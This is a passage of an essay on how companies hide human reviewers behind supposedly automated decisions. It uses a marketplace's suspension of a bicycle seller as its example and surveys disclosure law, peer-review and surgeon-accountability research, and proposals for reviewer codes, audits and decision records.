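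Although the case was about reading data rather than making decisions, it gives people an indirect way to detect faux automation. The bicycle seller could ask when the marketplace's staff consulted her data and why. If they did so two minutes before the suspension to review a suspected breach, a person probably made the decision, whatever the email implied. She might also learn the name of the outsourcing firm. In January 2023 the same court held that people are generally entitled to know the actual identity of the organisations that receive their data, and an outside contractor probably counts as one.

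American law goes further for one group of experts. A Labor Department regulation, 29 CFR 2560.503-1, governs claims under most private employers' health and disability plans. Suppose a plan refuses to pay for an operation because it considers the operation medically unnecessary, and the patient appeals. The plan must then:

- have someone new decide the appeal, who is neither the person who refused the claim nor that person's subordinate
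- consult a health professional with appropriate training and experience in the relevant field of medicine
- provide for identifying the medical or vocational experts whose advice it obtained about the refusal, even if it did not rely on that advice

The last rule stops a plan from collecting three opinions and mentioning only the doctor who agreed with it. A patient who knows the expert's name can check whether the person who advised on a spinal operation is a spinal surgeon or a dermatologist. A lawyer who handles many claims can notice when the same doctor repeatedly advises the same insurer. In *Black & Decker v. Nord* (2003), the US Supreme Court acknowledged the concern that doctors whom plans hire repeatedly may have an incentive to find claimants fit for work.

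The regulation covers experts who gave advice, and the person who decides the claim may not be one of them. It also can't guarantee that a named expert gave the case any thought, as the signatures of Cigna's doctors illustrate. The regulation partly addresses that by requiring a fresh decision on appeal. A name is most useful alongside the expert's reasons, and the regulation entitles patients to the documents relevant to their claim.

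Health plans can meet this duty more easily than a marketplace could. A plan consults relatively few doctors, who are licensed and already sign their work, and a patient can look up their qualifications. If the marketplace named a temporary contractor with two days' training, the bicycle seller could find little about that person except perhaps a social media profile.

The rules fit together as follows.

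| What the company must disclose | Main rules | What it can usually keep hidden |
|---|---|---|
| That a person took part | DSA statements of reasons, which cover the use of automated means; GDPR Article 22, which covers only solely automated decisions | How much real choice the person had |
| That the person was competent | DSA reports on moderators; evidence in court, as in the Uber case | The skill, workload and record of any one reviewer |
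| How to reach a person | Platform Work Directive; DSA complaint rules; California's AB 1609 | Whether the contact person made the decision |
| Who the person was | The US benefit-claims rule, for expert advisers; *Pankki S*, only where the name is essential | The decider's name, in most cases |

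## Do people judge better when they can be identified?

The law usually lets a company keep the decider's name from the affected person. One argument for naming deciders anyway is that people take more care over decisions that others can trace to them. Researchers have tested versions of this idea on scientists, surgeons, pilots and students, with mixed results, partly because the studies put people under different kinds of pressure. In the case of the contractor who suspended the bicycle seller, the marketplace could:

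- make the contractor identifiable, by putting a name in the email or a reviewer code in its own records
- require the contractor to justify the suspension, for example to a supervisor who asks why a weak match was enough
- publish the contractor's results, such as the share of suspensions that sellers overturn on appeal

Being identifiable and having to explain one's decisions don't always go together. A scientist who signs a review may never have to answer a question about it, while a contractor known to outsiders only by a code may have to explain every decision to an auditor.

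### Scientists who sign their reviews

Scientific journals usually ask other researchers to review a paper before publishing it. Most journals in biology and medicine tell these reviewers who wrote the paper but don't tell the authors who reviewed it. *Effect of open peer review on quality of reviews and on reviewers' recommendations* (van Rooyen, Godlee and colleagues, 1999) tested asking reviewers to be named at the BMJ, a British medical journal. An editor chose two reviewers for each of 125 papers, and a computer program randomly picked which one would be asked to share their name with the authors. The other stayed anonymous. Two editors then scored each review from 1 to 5 without knowing which reviewer had agreed to be named.

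Named reviewers averaged 3.09 and anonymous ones 3.06. The researchers had decided beforehand that only a difference of 0.4 or more would matter to an editor. The trial could rule out a difference that large, because the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.12 points worse to 0.19 points better for the named reviewers. Both groups spent about the same time on their reviews.

Asking reviewers to sign did seem to deter some of them. Of the 125 reviewers first invited in each group, 44 (35%) declined when the journal asked to reveal their names and 29 (23%) declined when it did not. The difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.0499), and only nine of the 44 said they declined mainly because they opposed named review.

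The scores measured how well a reviewer discussed a paper's methods, supported criticisms and made useful suggestions. Van Rooyen and colleagues acknowledge that the scores did not measure whether the criticisms were correct. A thorough but mistaken review could therefore score well, so the trial is better evidence about reviewers' effort than about their accuracy.

By the time of a later BMJ trial, all the journal's reviewers signed their reports to authors. In *Effect on peer review of telling reviewers that their signed reviews might be posted on the web*, van Rooyen, Delamothe and Evans (2010) told a random half that their report might also appear on the journal's website. These reviewers spent an average of 182 minutes on their reviews, compared with 157 for the others, but editors rated their reviews only 0.04 points higher, which was not a significant difference.

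In that trial, 55% of the people invited declined to take part, and the most common reason was being too busy. They declined before they knew which group they would be in, so the figure does not measure the effect of publicity. The reviewers who took part had all accepted that their signed reports might go online. People who dislike the idea were not in the experiment and might have reacted differently.

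Other journals found slightly larger benefits. In a trial at the British Journal of Psychiatry, signed reviews scored 5.5% higher than unsigned ones, and 76% of the reviewers asked were willing to sign, according to *Retrospective analysis of the quality of reports by author-suggested and non-author-suggested reviewers*. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* (Bruce, Chauvin and colleagues, 2016) combined the randomised trials and found that revealing reviewers' identities raised review quality by 0.14 standard deviations. That is about 0.1 points on the BMJ's scale, a quarter of the difference the BMJ's researchers considered worthwhile. Some of these trials revealed the reviewer's name only to the other reviewer. The combined results showed no significant effect on the time reviewers spent.

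More recent evidence is broadly similar. *The academic impact of Open Science*, a 2025 literature review, describes the effects on quality as neutral to positive. It includes an analysis of journals that let reviewers choose whether to sign, which found that signed reviews were 15% longer on average. But reviewers may just be more willing to sign a long, careful report that they're proud of.

The largest effect was on what reviewers recommended. Bruce and colleagues found that the odds of recommending rejection were 44% lower when reviewers expected someone to learn their identity, though the trials varied widely. If anonymous reviewers recommended rejecting half of all papers, named reviewers would recommend rejecting about 36%. Nobody knows whether this made the recommendations better, because the trials had no independent measure of which papers deserved publication. Named reviewers may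 have dropped unfair objections, or they may have avoided offending colleagues who might later review their work.

### Surgeons whose results are public

Signing a review exposes one piece of work to a few readers, but in some places anyone can look up how many of a surgeon's patients died. New York began publishing hospitals' death rates after heart bypass operations in 1990, and it added rates for individual surgeons a year later, after the newspaper Newsday won a court case. Pennsylvania soon published similar "report cards".

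Hannan and colleagues (1994), in *Improving the Outcomes of Coronary Artery Bypass Surgery in New York State*, reported that the death rate, adjusted for how ill the patients were, fell from 4.17% in 1989 to 2.45% in 1992. This adjustment compares actual deaths with the number expected from patients' recorded ages and illnesses. But a surgeon may notice that a patient is frail in ways the records don't capture, and turning that patient away improves the surgeon's published death rate without making any operation safer.

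In *Is More Information Better?*, Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003) looked for this kind of selection using 1987 to 1994 records from Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people. They compared changes in New York and Pennsylvania with changes in states without report cards, which helps separate the effect of publication from national trends in heart surgery. They also followed heart-attack patients in general, including those who never had an operation, because figures for surgical patients alone would miss anyone surgeons had turned away.

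After the report cards appeared, bypass surgery in the two states shifted towards healthier patients. Sicker patients also became more likely to be treated at teaching hospitals, which may have suited them better. But overall, treatment cost more and health outcomes got worse, particularly for the sicker patients. Dranove and colleagues concluded that the report cards had done more harm than good, at least in the short run.

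Surgeons' own answers support this explanation. *Public Reporting in Cardiothoracic Surgery*, a 2026 review, describes a survey in which 66% of New York heart surgeons said publication affected whom they would treat. They were less likely to operate on a high-risk bypass patient than on an equally risky patient with a torn aorta, for whom the state published no results. Still, Kelham, Wragg and Jones (2019), in *Public reporting of PCI operator outcomes*, note that reviews of the mostly North American research find a generally positive effect and possibly fewer deaths, but caution that the individual studies differ too much for a firm conclusion.

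In England, the heart surgeons' professional society started more gently in 2003, listing surgeons by name but stating only whether each one met its standard, according to *Factors which influence the cardiac surgeon's decision not to operate on patients*. A surgeon met the standard if their death rate fell within the 99.99% confidence interval around the national average. If 2% of patients died nationally, a surgeon with 200 operations would be expected to have four deaths and would fail only at about 15. The Guardian then used freedom of information law to obtain surgeons' actual death rates and published them.

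From 2013 the National Health Service published results for individual consultants in a range of specialties, including bowel cancer surgeons. Vallance, Fearnhead and colleagues (2018) checked what happened to 111,431 English patients diagnosed with bowel cancer between 2011 and 2015, in a study published in the BMJ.

| | Before publication | After publication |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who had major surgery | 63.3% | 63.2% |
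| Share of those operations recorded as planned | 84.5% | 84.4% |
| Predicted deaths within 90 days of planned surgery | 2.7% | 2.7% |
| Actual deaths within 90 days of planned surgery | 2.8% | 2.1% |

If surgeons had begun to avoid risky patients, the share of patients having surgery or the predicted death rate should have fallen. Surgeons could also have protected their figures by recording risky planned operations as emergencies, which did not count towards the published results. *Using a National Representative Sample to Evaluate the Integrity of the 30-Day Surgical Mortality Metric* lists such reclassification among the known ways of manipulating this kind of data. Neither avoidance nor reclassification happened to any noticeable extent, and deaths fell faster than the earlier trend would predict.

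Differences between the two settings could explain the contrasting results. A New York surgeon who turned down a heart patient could often suggest drugs or a less invasive procedure to open the artery, but surgery is usually the main hope of curing bowel cancer. In England a team of specialists normally discusses each cancer patient's treatment, so one nervous surgeon has less control over who gets an operation. American surgeons also depend more on referrals for their income, so they have more to lose from a bad figure.

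Dranove and colleagues had other states for comparison, but Vallance and colleagues compared England only with its own past, so something else that improved in 2013 could account for part of the fall in deaths. Neither study can separate the effect of publishing results from the effect of measuring them, because surgeons who see that colleagues lose fewer patients may change how they work even if the public never sees the figures. *Professional autonomy and surveillance*, a case study of English heart surgery, cites evidence that patients generally don't use published results to make decisions, which suggests that any benefit comes mainly through the surgeons and their hospitals.

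### When having to explain helps

Psychologists have studied accountability under more controlled conditions, usually by telling some people that they will have to explain their judgments to someone. Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed this research and found that accountability could reduce a bias, increase it or make no difference. It was most likely to make people think carefully and question their own views if they learned about it before forming an opinion, and if they expected an audience that:

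- had views they did not know
- cared about accuracy
- was more interested in how they reached the judgment than in a particular result
- knew the subject reasonably well
- had a legitimate reason to ask

It matters that the audience's views are unknown, because people who know what their audience wants can save effort by agreeing with it. If the contractor's supervisor obviously prefers suspensions, the contractor can suspend the seller and expect no questions, but if the supervisor might question either decision, the contractor has to consider both. *Do the Right Thing* describes this kind of conformity among advertising agency staff who took part in a simulated meeting about an advertisement. Accountability did not always lead them to emphasise the most accurate information, and could encourage them to stress whatever was acceptable to the people they felt answerable to.

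The timing matters because people who learn that they must explain a decision only after making it tend to look for evidence that they were right, which psychologists call defensive bolstering. If the contractor suspends an account and then learns that an auditor wants reasons, they might write a persuasive paragraph about the two photographs and become more confident in a bad decision.

Even sincere extra effort can make judgment worse. Thinking harder helps when people would otherwise overlook something, but people who expect to justify themselves may also give weight to irrelevant details or pick the option that is easiest to defend. An accountable contractor might treat the seller's spelling and profile picture as evidence. Hall (2015) cites research that links accountability to more age stereotyping and to flawed performance evaluations.

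These findings help explain why signing a review made so little difference. The BMJ's named reviewers knew before they started that they would be identified, but the journal did not require them to defend their reasoning to anyone. They also knew that part of their audience, the authors, wanted the papers accepted. That may be why named reviewers were less likely to recommend rejection.

### Accountability for process or for results

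The contractor is accountable for the process when a supervisor asks how they weighed the evidence, and for outcomes when their bonus depends on how many suspensions survive appeal. The surgeons' report cards were also a form of outcome accountability, since they counted deaths and did not assess how well anyone had operated.

Laboratory studies have tended to favour holding people accountable for their process rather than their results. In *Effects of Procedural and Outcome Accountability on Judgment Quality*, Siegel-Jacobs and Yates (1996) found that people made better judgments when they expected to justify their procedure than when they expected to be assessed only on their results. Results also depend partly on luck. A contractor may reason well from two misleading photographs and still be wrong, and a penalty for that teaches them very little except to avoid risk.

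Accountability for results can work better over longer periods. In a ten-month forecasting tournament, organisers randomly assigned more than a thousand people to be accountable for the accuracy of their forecasts, for how they reasoned, or for both. Those accountable for accuracy did better than those accountable for reasoning, and the gap grew over time. Accountability for reasoning, however, led forecasters to share knowledge that helped others. Those accountable for both got some of each advantage.

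The forecasters could eventually find out whether they had been right. Unlike surgeons, who can refuse difficult patients, they could not refuse difficult questions to protect their scores. Reviewers at a marketplace seldom get such clear feedback, because a wrongly suspended seller may never appeal. Asking about the reviewer's process may then be the only way to find the mistake.

### People who check automated advice

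Many hidden deciders get recommendations from software and may rely on them too much, a tendency researchers call automation bias. In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka describes an experiment in which 80 students completed simulated flying tasks. Half had a computer aid that alerted them to events and told them how to respond. These students knew that the aid sometimes made mistakes and that their other instruments never did.

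When the aid failed to report six events, students who relied on it missed an average of 2.44, while those without an aid missed 0.18. When it gave six wrong instructions that the instruments contradicted, students followed 3.92 of them on average. The aid was still useful overall. Students who had it responded correctly to about 89 of 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) added accountability to a similar task in *Accountability and Automation Bias*. Students who expected to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions missed fewer events and followed fewer wrong instructions. Students accountable for other things, such as speed, did not show the same benefit. A contractor whose manager checks only the number of cases cleared per hour is likewise accountable for speed rather than accuracy.

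The effect on professionals is less certain. In an earlier experiment with airline pilots, reported in *Automation bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that imposing accountability made no significant difference. Pilots who already felt accountable did check the automation more and made fewer errors, but the researchers only noticed this afterwards. Conscientious pilots may both feel more accountable and check more, without one causing the other. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance in a Visual Search Task?*, 52 students tried to identify targets in a simulated combat task. Those with a less reliable aid made more errors, but accountability eliminated this difference.

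These aids were much simpler than current AI systems. In *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, Romeo and Conti (2025) describe research on automation bias in modern AI-driven workplaces as limited. In April 2026, Dharanikota and Ilango registered *Trust, Accountability, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice*, a plan for experiments on how accountability affects people's use of an algorithm's forecasts. One experiment is meant to separate the effects of who takes the blame for mistakes, whether anyone monitors performance, and whether users can challenge the AI's output. They had not yet collected data, so the plan contains no results.

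The older findings may not fully apply to modern AI systems. The students could always check the aid against an accurate instrument, but a reviewer who doubts an AI system's assessment of a listing may have nothing equally reliable to consult. Modern systems can also write a plausible explanation for whatever they recommend, and a reviewer who has to give reasons could copy it.

Accountability might increase reliance on software. In *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla suggest that a manager who must report to others considers how much those people will value an algorithm's advice. If the contractor's supervisor trusts the software, the contractor will find it easier to defend following a mistaken recommendation than overruling it.

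### Whether affected people think the decision is fairer

A company might disclose who makes its decisions to gain trust, even if disclosure didn't improve the decisions. In *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Yurrita, Verma and colleagues at Delft University of Technology (2025) studied how people see decisions with and without a human involved. Their example was a city that looks for illegal holiday rentals.

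They first interviewed 21 people who let out property to tourists. Most thought human involvement meant someone who could correct the AI when it made a decision, and only three were interested in the people who had helped develop it. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues draw a similar distinction between deciding cases and designing systems.

The researchers then ran an online experiment with 223 people. Each read one of eight versions of a story about a reported property. In half, the AI alone decided whether to send the owner a warning letter. In the others, it only flagged the property, and a civil servant assessed its output and decided. The versions also varied the type of AI model and whether its data came from public registers or from cameras.

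Participants considered the combination of AI and civil servant more capable than the AI alone, and this difference accounted for about 32% of the variation in their ratings. They also rated the combination as more benevolent, though its average was still negative, at −0.49 on a scale from −3 to 3, compared with −1.68 for the AI alone. In an analysis that Yurrita and colleagues had not planned in advance, participants rated the process with a civil servant about 1.25 points fairer on a seven-point scale.

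Some earlier studies found no such difference. Yurrita and colleagues suggest this may be because in those studies a human only supervised an AI that made the decisions, while in their own study a civil servant had the final say. If so, people may care whether a human has real influence, and a company would gain little by announcing that someone "oversees" its system.

The experiment did not compare different human deciders, and participants did not learn the civil servant's name, training or workload, so it offers no evidence that naming a decider makes a process seem fairer. Participants also judged a fictional process from its description. They would presumably have given the same ratings if the civil servant had actually approved every warning without looking, so a company that rubber-stamps decisions could benefit from the same description.

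People may also care who checks the decision-maker. In another experiment based on written scenarios, *When artificial intelligence meets accountability* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that citizens considered it more legitimate for humans than for AI systems to demand an explanation. If that applies to companies as well as governments, a marketplace that used software to audit its contractors might catch more mistakes but persuade fewer sellers that the audit was fair.

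### Reviewers in a queue

None of these experiments tested hidden reviewers who work through queues, and the results may not apply to them. A BMJ reviewer spends two or three hours on a paper, usually as a volunteer. Reviewers in the 2010 trial spent about 16% longer when their reviews might be published. The same increase would give the bicycle contractor a little over six extra seconds, and a strict quota would not allow even that.

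Naming the contractor to the seller could also bias decisions in the seller's favor. Sellers who lose their accounts would know who suspended them and might complain or retaliate. Buyers who end up with stolen bicycles because a contractor dismissed a good match would probably never learn about the review. The contractor would therefore have a personal reason to dismiss doubtful cases, much as named scientists recommended fewer rejections. This might help honest sellers, but only through leniency that would help dishonest sellers too.

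The surgeons protected their figures mainly by choosing easier cases, which is harder for a contractor who takes whatever case comes next in a queue. But many queues let reviewers skip a case or pass it to a colleague. If the marketplace rewarded low error rates, its contractors might start avoiding difficult listings, which it could detect by counting skipped cases under each reviewer code.

The marketplace could fairly easily create the conditions that Lerner and Tetlock identify without naming anyone to the public. It could tell contractors in advance that an experienced auditor will pick some of their cases at random, both suspensions and dismissals, and ask how they reached the decision. The auditor would know each contractor by a code and not reveal a preferred answer. To test this, the marketplace could introduce it for a random half of its contractors and secretly give both halves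 some files where it already knows whether the bicycle was stolen.

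## How much should be disclosed, and to whom?

The marketplace could let an auditor question its contractors without telling anyone outside who they are. It would still have to decide what to tell the seller, what to show a regulator and what to publish. It would have some good reasons to say little, several of which protect the contractor more than the company.

### The case for keeping reviewers hidden

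Reviewers can be in physical danger. In 2017 the Guardian reported that a software fault at Facebook had exposed the personal profiles of more than 1,000 moderators to administrators of groups they had acted against, including suspected terrorist groups. One contract moderator in Ireland went into hiding abroad for months after learning that their profile had been viewed by people linked to a banned group.

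The French judges' union USM (2025) describes a threat from organised crime and repeated violent attacks on court staff, which social media have intensified. French police officers have asked for similar protection. In its leaflet *Anonymisation des policiers* (2026), the police union UN1TÉ welcomed a law letting officers go by an administrative number if someone threatened their lives or their families. Such a number works much like a reviewer code, since the police force still knows whose it is. But the Constitutional Council struck down part of the law in August 2026. Boursorama's *Tous les policiers et gendarmes sous pseudonyme?* (2026) reports that the Council found the scope of the rules on pseudonyms too imprecise. The interior minister has asked for a new draft.

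Publishing a list of reviewers would make them easier to bribe. In 2020 US prosecutors charged six people over a scheme to bribe Amazon employees and contractors, partly to get suspended sellers back on the site. Even without bribes or threats, reviewers may become lenient towards people who know their names, as the scientists who signed their reviews seem to have done.

Naming a low-paid worker also invites people to blame that worker for decisions made higher up. If the email had named the contractor, the seller would probably have complained about the contractor rather than the forty-second quota. The marketplace might prefer that, because dismissing one contractor costs less than giving all of them more time.

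Organisations worry, too, that people will use what they learn to cheat. The legal scholars Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, call this "gaming" and argue that a disclosure makes it a serious risk only if four conditions hold:

- The organisation judges people by imperfect signs of what it really wants to know, which leaves room to cheat.
- The disclosure concerns something that people can change to improve their chances.
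- Changing it costs them little enough to be worthwhile.
- The change makes them look more deserving without making them so.

If the marketplace announced exactly which details its reviewers compare in photographs, all four conditions would hold, because a thief could take new pictures from another angle. Announcing that reviewers have two days' training would not meet the second condition, because sellers can't change that. An honest seller who sends a receipt after learning that it would help is correcting a mistake rather than gaming the review.

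The remaining argument against disclosure is trade secrecy. A company may have spent years developing a fraud-review manual, and a rival who could read it would save that expense. Cofone and Strandburg accept that companies need some way to recover such investments. But this argument hardly applies to the number of reviewers, their training or their hours, which are working conditions rather than inventions.

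### Hiding which person decided

Brennan-Marquez, Levy and Susser came closest to an example of justified faux automation with firing squads and unsigned court opinions. In a firing squad, one rifle traditionally holds a blank cartridge, which they explain lets each member disclaim moral responsibility. The blank hides who fired a live round from the shooters as well as from everyone else. But nobody thinks a machine fired, and the shooters did not choose the sentence. A court did, and its judges are usually known. Because the arrangement protects only the people who carry out a decision, it is a poor model for hiding whoever made it.

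Unsigned opinions are closer, because the judges do decide. Still, the court gives its reasons, and readers usually know which judges sat. In *Bush v. Gore*, which settled the 2000 US presidential election, the majority opinion was unsigned, but four justices signed dissents, so readers could identify the other five. They could not tell who had written the majority opinion. That makes it harder to hold its author to the same reasoning in a later case, but anyone can still question the court's reasoning in this one.

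Both practices hide only which person acted. Money-laundering cases are harder because there is a good reason to hide from the affected person, at least for a while, that anybody looked. In Britain and the United States, a bank that reports a customer's suspicious payments to the authorities generally may not tell the customer about the report. Staff will often have studied the account, and admitting this could warn a criminal to move the money. However, this secrecy does not require the bank to pretend that software decided, and the authorities still receive the report.

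### France's ban on comparing judges

A French law of March 2019 forbids anyone to reuse the identities of judges or court clerks for "evaluating, analyzing or predicting their actual or supposed professional practices", as translated in ABA Journal's *France bans publishing of judicial analytics and prompts criminal penalty*. The maximum sentence is five years in prison. Verfassungsblog's *France Criminalises Research on Judges* (2019) calls France the first country to ban such research explicitly. Repeating the asylum studies that found large differences between American judges could be a crime in France.

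The French law banning the naming of judges was partly a response to a study that used machine learning to compare judges in asylum cases and found large discrepancies. According to Legal Futures' *French law banning naming of judges "will not stop analytics"*, judges were reportedly alarmed by information suggesting that some of them routinely rejected asylum claims. French lawyers then asked for the same protection.

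The French government was making court decisions freely available online, normally with judges' names left in. An amendment published by the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, said this openness should not lead to profiling or ranking. An official report had warned that scores for individual judges could lead to personal campaigns against them and let litigants shop for a favourable court. It also warned that people could lose faith in justice if they thought results depended on the judge rather than the law. The developer of SupraLegem, a tool for analysing French court decisions, recounts this in pommedeterresautee's *Rapport Cadiet to Article 33*, and told the inquiry that judges' names added nothing to that kind of analysis.

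The worry about shopping for judges is realistic. In Texas, plaintiffs have brought politically important cases in Amarillo because one judge hears nearly all the civil cases filed there. This works only if plaintiffs can predict which judge will get the case, so random assignment would prevent it without a ban on research. A stronger argument for the ban is that French courts often decide in panels, deliberate in secret and publish no dissents. A table of results by judge could therefore attribute decisions to judges who had voted against them.

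Verfassungsblog objects that the ban covers traditional legal scholarship as well as statistics, so a professor could commit an offence by tracing how one judge's reasoning had developed. The ban also protects public confidence by preventing people from checking whether that confidence is deserved. If two judges in the same court treat similar asylum seekers very differently, the applicants have more reason than anyone to know.

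The law lets everyone know who the judges are but forbids comparing them, which is almost the reverse of a reviewer code. The code would be more useful to an applicant who wants to know whether the result depended on luck.

Since then, there has been pressure to hide the names as well. In June 2025, two unions representing court staff and judges asked the justice minister to remove all their members' names from published decisions (UNSA-SJ et USM, 2025). Article 10 of a 2026 criminal justice bill would have removed the names both from published decisions and from copies given to third parties. According to a further amendment in the Assemblée nationale, the aim is to prevent anyone from profiling court staff with generative AI.

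In June 2026 deputies adopted amendments deleting the article. K/Bidi, Castor and colleagues (2026) argued in *Amendement n° 26* that companies with money could keep building their own databases or reconstruct the missing information, while citizens and independent researchers would lose access. Houlié (2026) said in *Amendement n° 6* that decisions would become harder to understand. In their amendment in the Assemblée nationale, another group of deputies cited the 1789 Declaration of the Rights of Man, under which society may require any public official to account for their work.

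The point about companies also applies to the 2019 ban. The ban is easier to enforce against researchers, who have to publish their work, than against a large law firm that quietly keeps a spreadsheet on judges.

### When secrecy serves the organisation

Most of these arguments assume that whoever keeps the secret does so for the public's benefit. Cofone and Strandburg doubt this. They use economists' principal-agent model, in which an agent acts for a principal but may have different interests, and the principal can't see everything the agent does. They treat the public as the principal and the organisations that design or use decision systems as its agents. This plainly fits a government department. They extend it to private employers, landlords, schools and lenders because laws, such as those against discrimination, give them duties towards the public.

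An organisation's interests can diverge from other people's when it designs its process. It may spend too little on accuracy because outsiders can't tell how much better it could do, or it may concentrate on the mistakes that people notice. Cofone and Strandburg give the example of officials who worry more about releasing a defendant who reoffends than about detaining many who would not have. Interests also diverge when someone asks how the process works, because the organisation bears the embarrassment and legal risk of answering while the benefits go mostly to others. It will therefore tend to exaggerate the danger that people will game the process and the value of its secrets, even if it believes in both.

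Cofone and Strandburg would start by making organisations publish how outcomes are distributed across social groups, along with an "error profile" showing how often the system makes each kind of mistake, overall and for each important group. Neither disclosure reveals trade secrets or helps anyone cheat.

Suppose the marketplace's reviewers handle 10,000 flagged listings, 1,000 of them for stolen bicycles. They suspend 900 of the thieves (90%) and 1,800 of the 9,000 honest sellers (20%). The marketplace could truthfully advertise that it catches 90% of thieves, but two-thirds of the people it suspends (1,800 of 2,700) have done nothing wrong.

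Under the proposal, a lopsided profile like this, or a large gap between groups, would create a presumption that the organisation must disclose more about how it decides. The marketplace could rebut that presumption, perhaps by showing that a missed theft does far more harm than a brief suspension. Not knowing its error rates would not exempt an organisation, because Cofone and Strandburg regard that ignorance as a warning sign in itself.

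How much more to disclose depends partly on how accurate the system is. On one view, gaming is usually little threat to a very accurate system, because the easiest way to look deserving is to be deserving, and secrecy about a very inaccurate one protects little of value. This view accepts that between these extremes, a secret and imperfect test is sometimes the best available. It seems too relaxed about very inaccurate systems, though, because thieves could exploit a marketplace's bad photograph check for months while the marketplace developed a better one.

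They also see options between telling everyone and telling no one, because affected people, competitors and the general public want different information and could use it differently. They prefer to start with publication, but sensitive details can go to an independent auditor, an expert agency, or a court that orders the parties to keep them confidential. These intermediaries can have interests of their own, so it matters who pays the auditor.

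### From algorithms to people

The argument about self-interest applies at least as well to human review, where more parties can conceal problems. The contractor may click through cases without looking, the outsourcing firm may bill for training it skipped, and the marketplace may set a quota that makes careful work impossible. Each has a reason not to tell the next, so even an honest marketplace may publish a false description of its own reviews.

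An online marketplace is less obviously an agent of the public. Losing an account for selling second-hand bicycles is less serious than being refused a mortgage, and the case for compulsory disclosure is weaker where sellers can easily go elsewhere. It is stronger when someone depends on the account for a living.

Error profiles are easy to apply to human decisions too, since a wrongful suspension counts the same whether a program or a person made it. The marketplace can also calculate them for each reviewer code, but it should not publish those individual figures without good reason. A reviewer with few cases may have a high error rate by chance, and reviewers might avoid hard cases, as some surgeons with public results avoided difficult patients.

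An organisation can copy a program and rerun it on the same case, but a person may have forgotten the case or may answer differently when tired. A person can, though, say what they looked at and why. Organisations can't plausibly argue that the public would not understand information about how people make these decisions, because judging whether forty seconds is long enough to spend on a case takes no knowledge of statistics or computer code.

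Cofone and Strandburg are mainly concerned with gaming and trade secrets. A disclosure scheme for human deciders must also account for the deciders' safety and privacy. This is the largest difference from disclosure about software, because people have families and home addresses.

### What each audience should learn

These considerations support giving four audiences different information.

| Audience | What it learns |
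|---|---|
| The affected person | That a person decided, that person's role and qualifications, the main reasons, and how to get a review by someone else |
| An auditor | Individual cases under reviewer codes, with workloads, instructions and error rates |
| A court or regulator | Everything the auditor sees, and names when the case requires them |
| The public | Totals, typical training and workload, error rates, and the name of a senior manager responsible for the process |

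Leaving the reviewer's name out of the notice to the affected person removes most of the danger of threats, bribes and scapegoating. The notice should also leave out the reviewer code, because if many sellers compared notices online, they could learn which decisions came from the same reviewer, and perhaps who it was. A case number is enough, because the marketplace can use it to find the code. Gaming remains a risk, because reasons detailed enough to help an honest seller may also help a thief. At a very small company, even "our reviewer" may identify the only person who does the job.

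The auditor can see the instructions and compare reviewers without helping thieves or competitors, as long as the auditor keeps the instructions confidential. This doesn't help contractors who dislike having every click recorded, and managers could use the same data to push them to work faster. The rules should therefore allow the records to be used only for checking quality, and contractors should be able to see their own. An auditor who depends on the marketplace for next year's contract may also be lenient with it.

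Courts and regulators sometimes need names, for instance if the seller has evidence that a rival's cousin reviewed her account, or if someone may have taken a bribe. They can keep a name confidential, as the English court did with junior officials in the dispute over protective equipment. This reduces the risk of harassment but can't remove it, because names can leak and a trial may have to be public. Judges should still be named by default, as in the Sara Sharif case.

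Publishing the name of a senior manager directs blame at someone who can change the quota. This addresses the worry about scapegoating better than anonymity alone, which leaves the public with nobody to hold responsible. The manager may still receive threats, but is better paid and better protected than a contractor, and chose a job with authority. Company-wide totals reveal very little to thieves, and possible embarrassment to the company is not a good reason to withhold them.

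### The records this needs

A marketplace can disclose none of this unless it recorded who did what. In *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021) propose designing decision systems so that outsiders can later check individual decisions and the whole process. They borrow the idea from English administrative law, in which courts mostly ask whether an official reached a decision properly, rather than whether the court would have decided the same way.

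They divide the process into four stages. Commissioning covers why the organisation wanted the system and what it bought from suppliers, including, for the marketplace, the contract that set the quota. Model building covers how developers trained and tested the software. Decision-making covers the individual cases, and investigation covers audits and what the organisation disclosed and to whom. Explanations of software usually cover only the model, so they would leave out the contractor.

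For each suspension, the marketplace should record:

- the software's match score, its version and what it proposed
- what the screen showed, and which items the reviewer opened
- when the reviewer opened and closed the case
- which decisions the reviewer had the power to make
- the decision and a short reason, written at the time
- the reviewer code
- any appeal, the code of the person who decided it, and the result

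Cobbe and colleagues stress that records must show what actually happened, because daily practice often departs from the official procedure. The marketplace's manual might require reviewers to read a seller's whole history, but only a log would show that the contractor closed the case after forty seconds without opening that history.

They also warn against recording everything. Huge files can make the important facts hard to find, and detailed logs about people are dangerous if they leak. They suggest that the information should be accurate, proportionate, understandable and relevant to whoever will ask for it. The marketplace could keep the list that links codes to names in a separate system, let only a few people open it, and log every time they do.

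Britain's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard offers a model for the public part. It is a template that central government departments must fill in and publish for software that significantly influences decisions affecting the public, or that deals with the public directly. A short section describes the tool for general readers. A longer one gives the details, including what decisions people make, how they review the software's output, what training they need, how someone can appeal and who the senior responsible owner is.

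Honest answers to those questions would expose faux automation, but departments have been slow to give them. In 2025, Parliament's Public Accounts Committee complained that departments had published only 33 records by January of that year, about a year after the government made the standard compulsory. The standard also does not cover private companies, and its records describe a tool only in general. The bicycle seller would learn that reviewers exist, but not what one of them did in her case.

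### Rewriting the suspension notice

The marketplace's email said only: "Our system has detected a breach of our rules and suspended your account." An adequate version might read:

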